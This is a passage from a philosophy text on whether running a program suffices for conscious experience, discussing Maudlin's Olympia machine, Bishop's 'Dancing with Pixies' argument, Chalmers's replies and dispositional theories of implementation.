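He argues that nobody can consistently hold all three of these claims:

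- Running the right program is enough for a toothache.
- Nothing has a toothache unless it is carrying out a non-trivial computation.
- Two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it.

If running the program is enough to produce a toothache, then Olympia, with its spare parts attached, has one. The arm alone computes nothing of interest, so it has no toothache. Yet what happens during the run is the same with or without the spare parts.

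Suppose we hang a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each spare, without touching them. The gears would now jam if anything released them, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and the toothache should stop. Or suppose the chains connecting the floats to the spares are slowly rusting. The toothache should end on the day the chains become too weak to pull the blocks away, even though they never have to pull them. Maudlin gives a similar example about brains. If two scans showed exactly the same neurons firing in exactly the same pattern, we would infer that the person had the same experience both times, without first asking whether some connection that played no part in either episode had broken in between.

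### Bishop's pixies

Bishop reaches a similar result by deletion, using Chalmers's method against him. He starts with a robot, R1, that has the kind of organisation Chalmers considers sufficient for experience. R1 looks steadily at a red square and reports its colour. Bishop then deletes, one at a time, the branches of the program that the robot doesn't take. The four-tick run of the three-state machine, for example, uses only three of the table's six entries, so we could delete the other three one by one without changing any sound it makes. The series ends with R2, which goes through the same states as R1 in a fixed order. Each robot differs from the one before it only in lacking a transition that neither makes. Bishop finds it implausible that the experience of red could fade at any point, and concludes that R2 would see the square just as R1 did.

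But under Putnam's labelling, a rock goes through the same fixed sequence of states. If R2 sees red because of its sequence, then so does the rock, and there are conscious minds throughout matter, like pixies. Bishop, who calls the argument "Dancing with Pixies", considers this conclusion absurd and infers that R1 never saw red merely by running a program. He and Nasuto still defend the argument in their 2026 paper.

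This threatens the standard reply to Putnam, which relies on what the rock would have done in other circumstances. If deleting the unused branches removes R1's experience, what R1 sees at noon depends on transitions it never makes. If the experience survives the deletions, a replay can be conscious, and the reply fails.

Chalmers answered that R2 is no longer sensitive to its input and "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop replies by imagining that the link between R1's camera and the memory that stores its image breaks, leaving a red square in the memory permanently. R1 is now as insensitive to the scene as R2, but its program runs as usual, so it should still see red, like a person hallucinating a red square. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the rest of R1's program would still respond differently if somebody put a green square into its memory, while R2's program would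 not.

Chalmers can say that Joe judges the uniforms to be bright because Joe has the same organisation as a person who makes that judgement. Bishop can't argue this way about R2, because he changes the organisation at every step. On a functional account of judgement, R2 produces the words "red square" without judging anything, so its judgement and its experience could fade together, as they do when we fall asleep. Bishop therefore needs a different premise, that a transition which never occurs can't contribute to experience.

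### Can unused parts matter?

Defenders of functional organisation can say that the spares in Olympia are machines that exist throughout the run, rather than events that never happen. Their present physical structure makes it true that they would take over. Locke imagined a man who happily stays in a locked room, talking to a friend. He never tries the bolt, but because of it he is not free to leave. Perhaps a toothache can likewise depend on machinery that stays idle.

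Maudlin would accept this about freedom, and he finds it fairly plausible for intelligence, which is a capacity. But a toothache is an event that is complete while it lasts, and he asks how something that has no influence on the event could make a difference to it. One reply is that the physical activity is different when the spares are present, because different things would have happened in other circumstances. Maudlin rejects this with the example of a pinball machine. If we remove pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, although it would have moved differently after a different launch.

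A better reply is that active parts can themselves have unexercised dispositions. A neuron that is firing is also disposed not to fire without stimulation, because of its current physical state. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, accepts that consciousness depends on activity and proposes a theory of implementation on which computing does too. He says computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, and doesn't require extraneous structure. If so, we can't turn a music box into a computer by surrounding it with spare machines.

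Dispositions also help explain the case of the piece of metal between the gears. A wine glass in a padded box is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if we dropped the box. In the same way, the metal could stop the gears from turning without removing their disposition to turn. Chalmers defined implementation by what a system would do, so he would have to revise his definition to allow for blocked dispositions. The rusting chains are harder to explain away, because the rust changes the chains themselves.

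*Conscious Computations*, another reply to Maudlin, distinguishes an algorithm for computing a function from the computations a machine carries out. Klara and Olympia may run the same program but carry out different computations. But anyone who uses this distinction to deny that Olympia has a toothache must give up the claim that running the right program is always enough to produce one.

Mallah (2014), in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, defends the counterfactual requirement with what he calls the partial-brain argument. He considers removing a brain's neurons a few at a time while supplying the rest with exactly the signals they would have received. The remaining neurons behave as before, but eventually none are left, and presumably there is no experience. So experience can fade or stop during the removals even though the surviving neurons never behave differently.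 Bishop can reply that this series removes neurons that were active, whereas he removes only transitions that never took place.

Chalmers's principle doesn't imply that every difference in organisation makes a difference to experience, so he can agree with Maudlin that cutting one unused connection leaves a toothache as it was. He can't say the same about cutting all of them, because he would then have to count a replay as conscious. His most natural position is that experience fades somewhere in Bishop's series as the robot loses the ability to respond to things. He then has to accept that what a system feels can depend on structure that is idle for as long as the feeling lasts. Tononi already accepts this about silent neurons, and Ma and Kanai need something similar to exclude recordings.

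Bishop and Nasuto face the same choice about metabolism. During one second of toothache, a nerve cell doesn't use most of its repair mechanisms. Suppose we could remove the unused ones for that second without disturbing anything the cell was doing. If the pain stopped, it depended on repairs that never took place. If the pain continued, it didn't require the organism to be able to maintain itself during that second, yet they say this ability distinguishes living things from robots. They could answer that experience depends only on the chemical processes going on at the time, but then they would need another reason to deny that a machine could have it.

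Maudlin is sympathetic to a functionalism that looks at how a system actually produces its behaviour. On this view, a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, since its parts would act on one another in the same pattern as neurons do, while Olympia's spare machinery would add nothing. A replay could be conscious only if its states caused one another in that pattern, and Putnam's rock would not be conscious merely because its successive states had suitable labels. The view still needs some counterfactuals. Maudlin discusses a brain whose neurons are scattered across the universe, each with a device that makes it fire on schedule. He says these neurons are no longer connected, because each would have fired whatever the others did. But these counterfactuals concern neurons that take part in the process, not machinery that stands idle beside it. If he is right, a functional description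 can determine an experience only if it includes how each state actually caused the next. A machine table leaves that out, which is why Klara and Olympia can share one.
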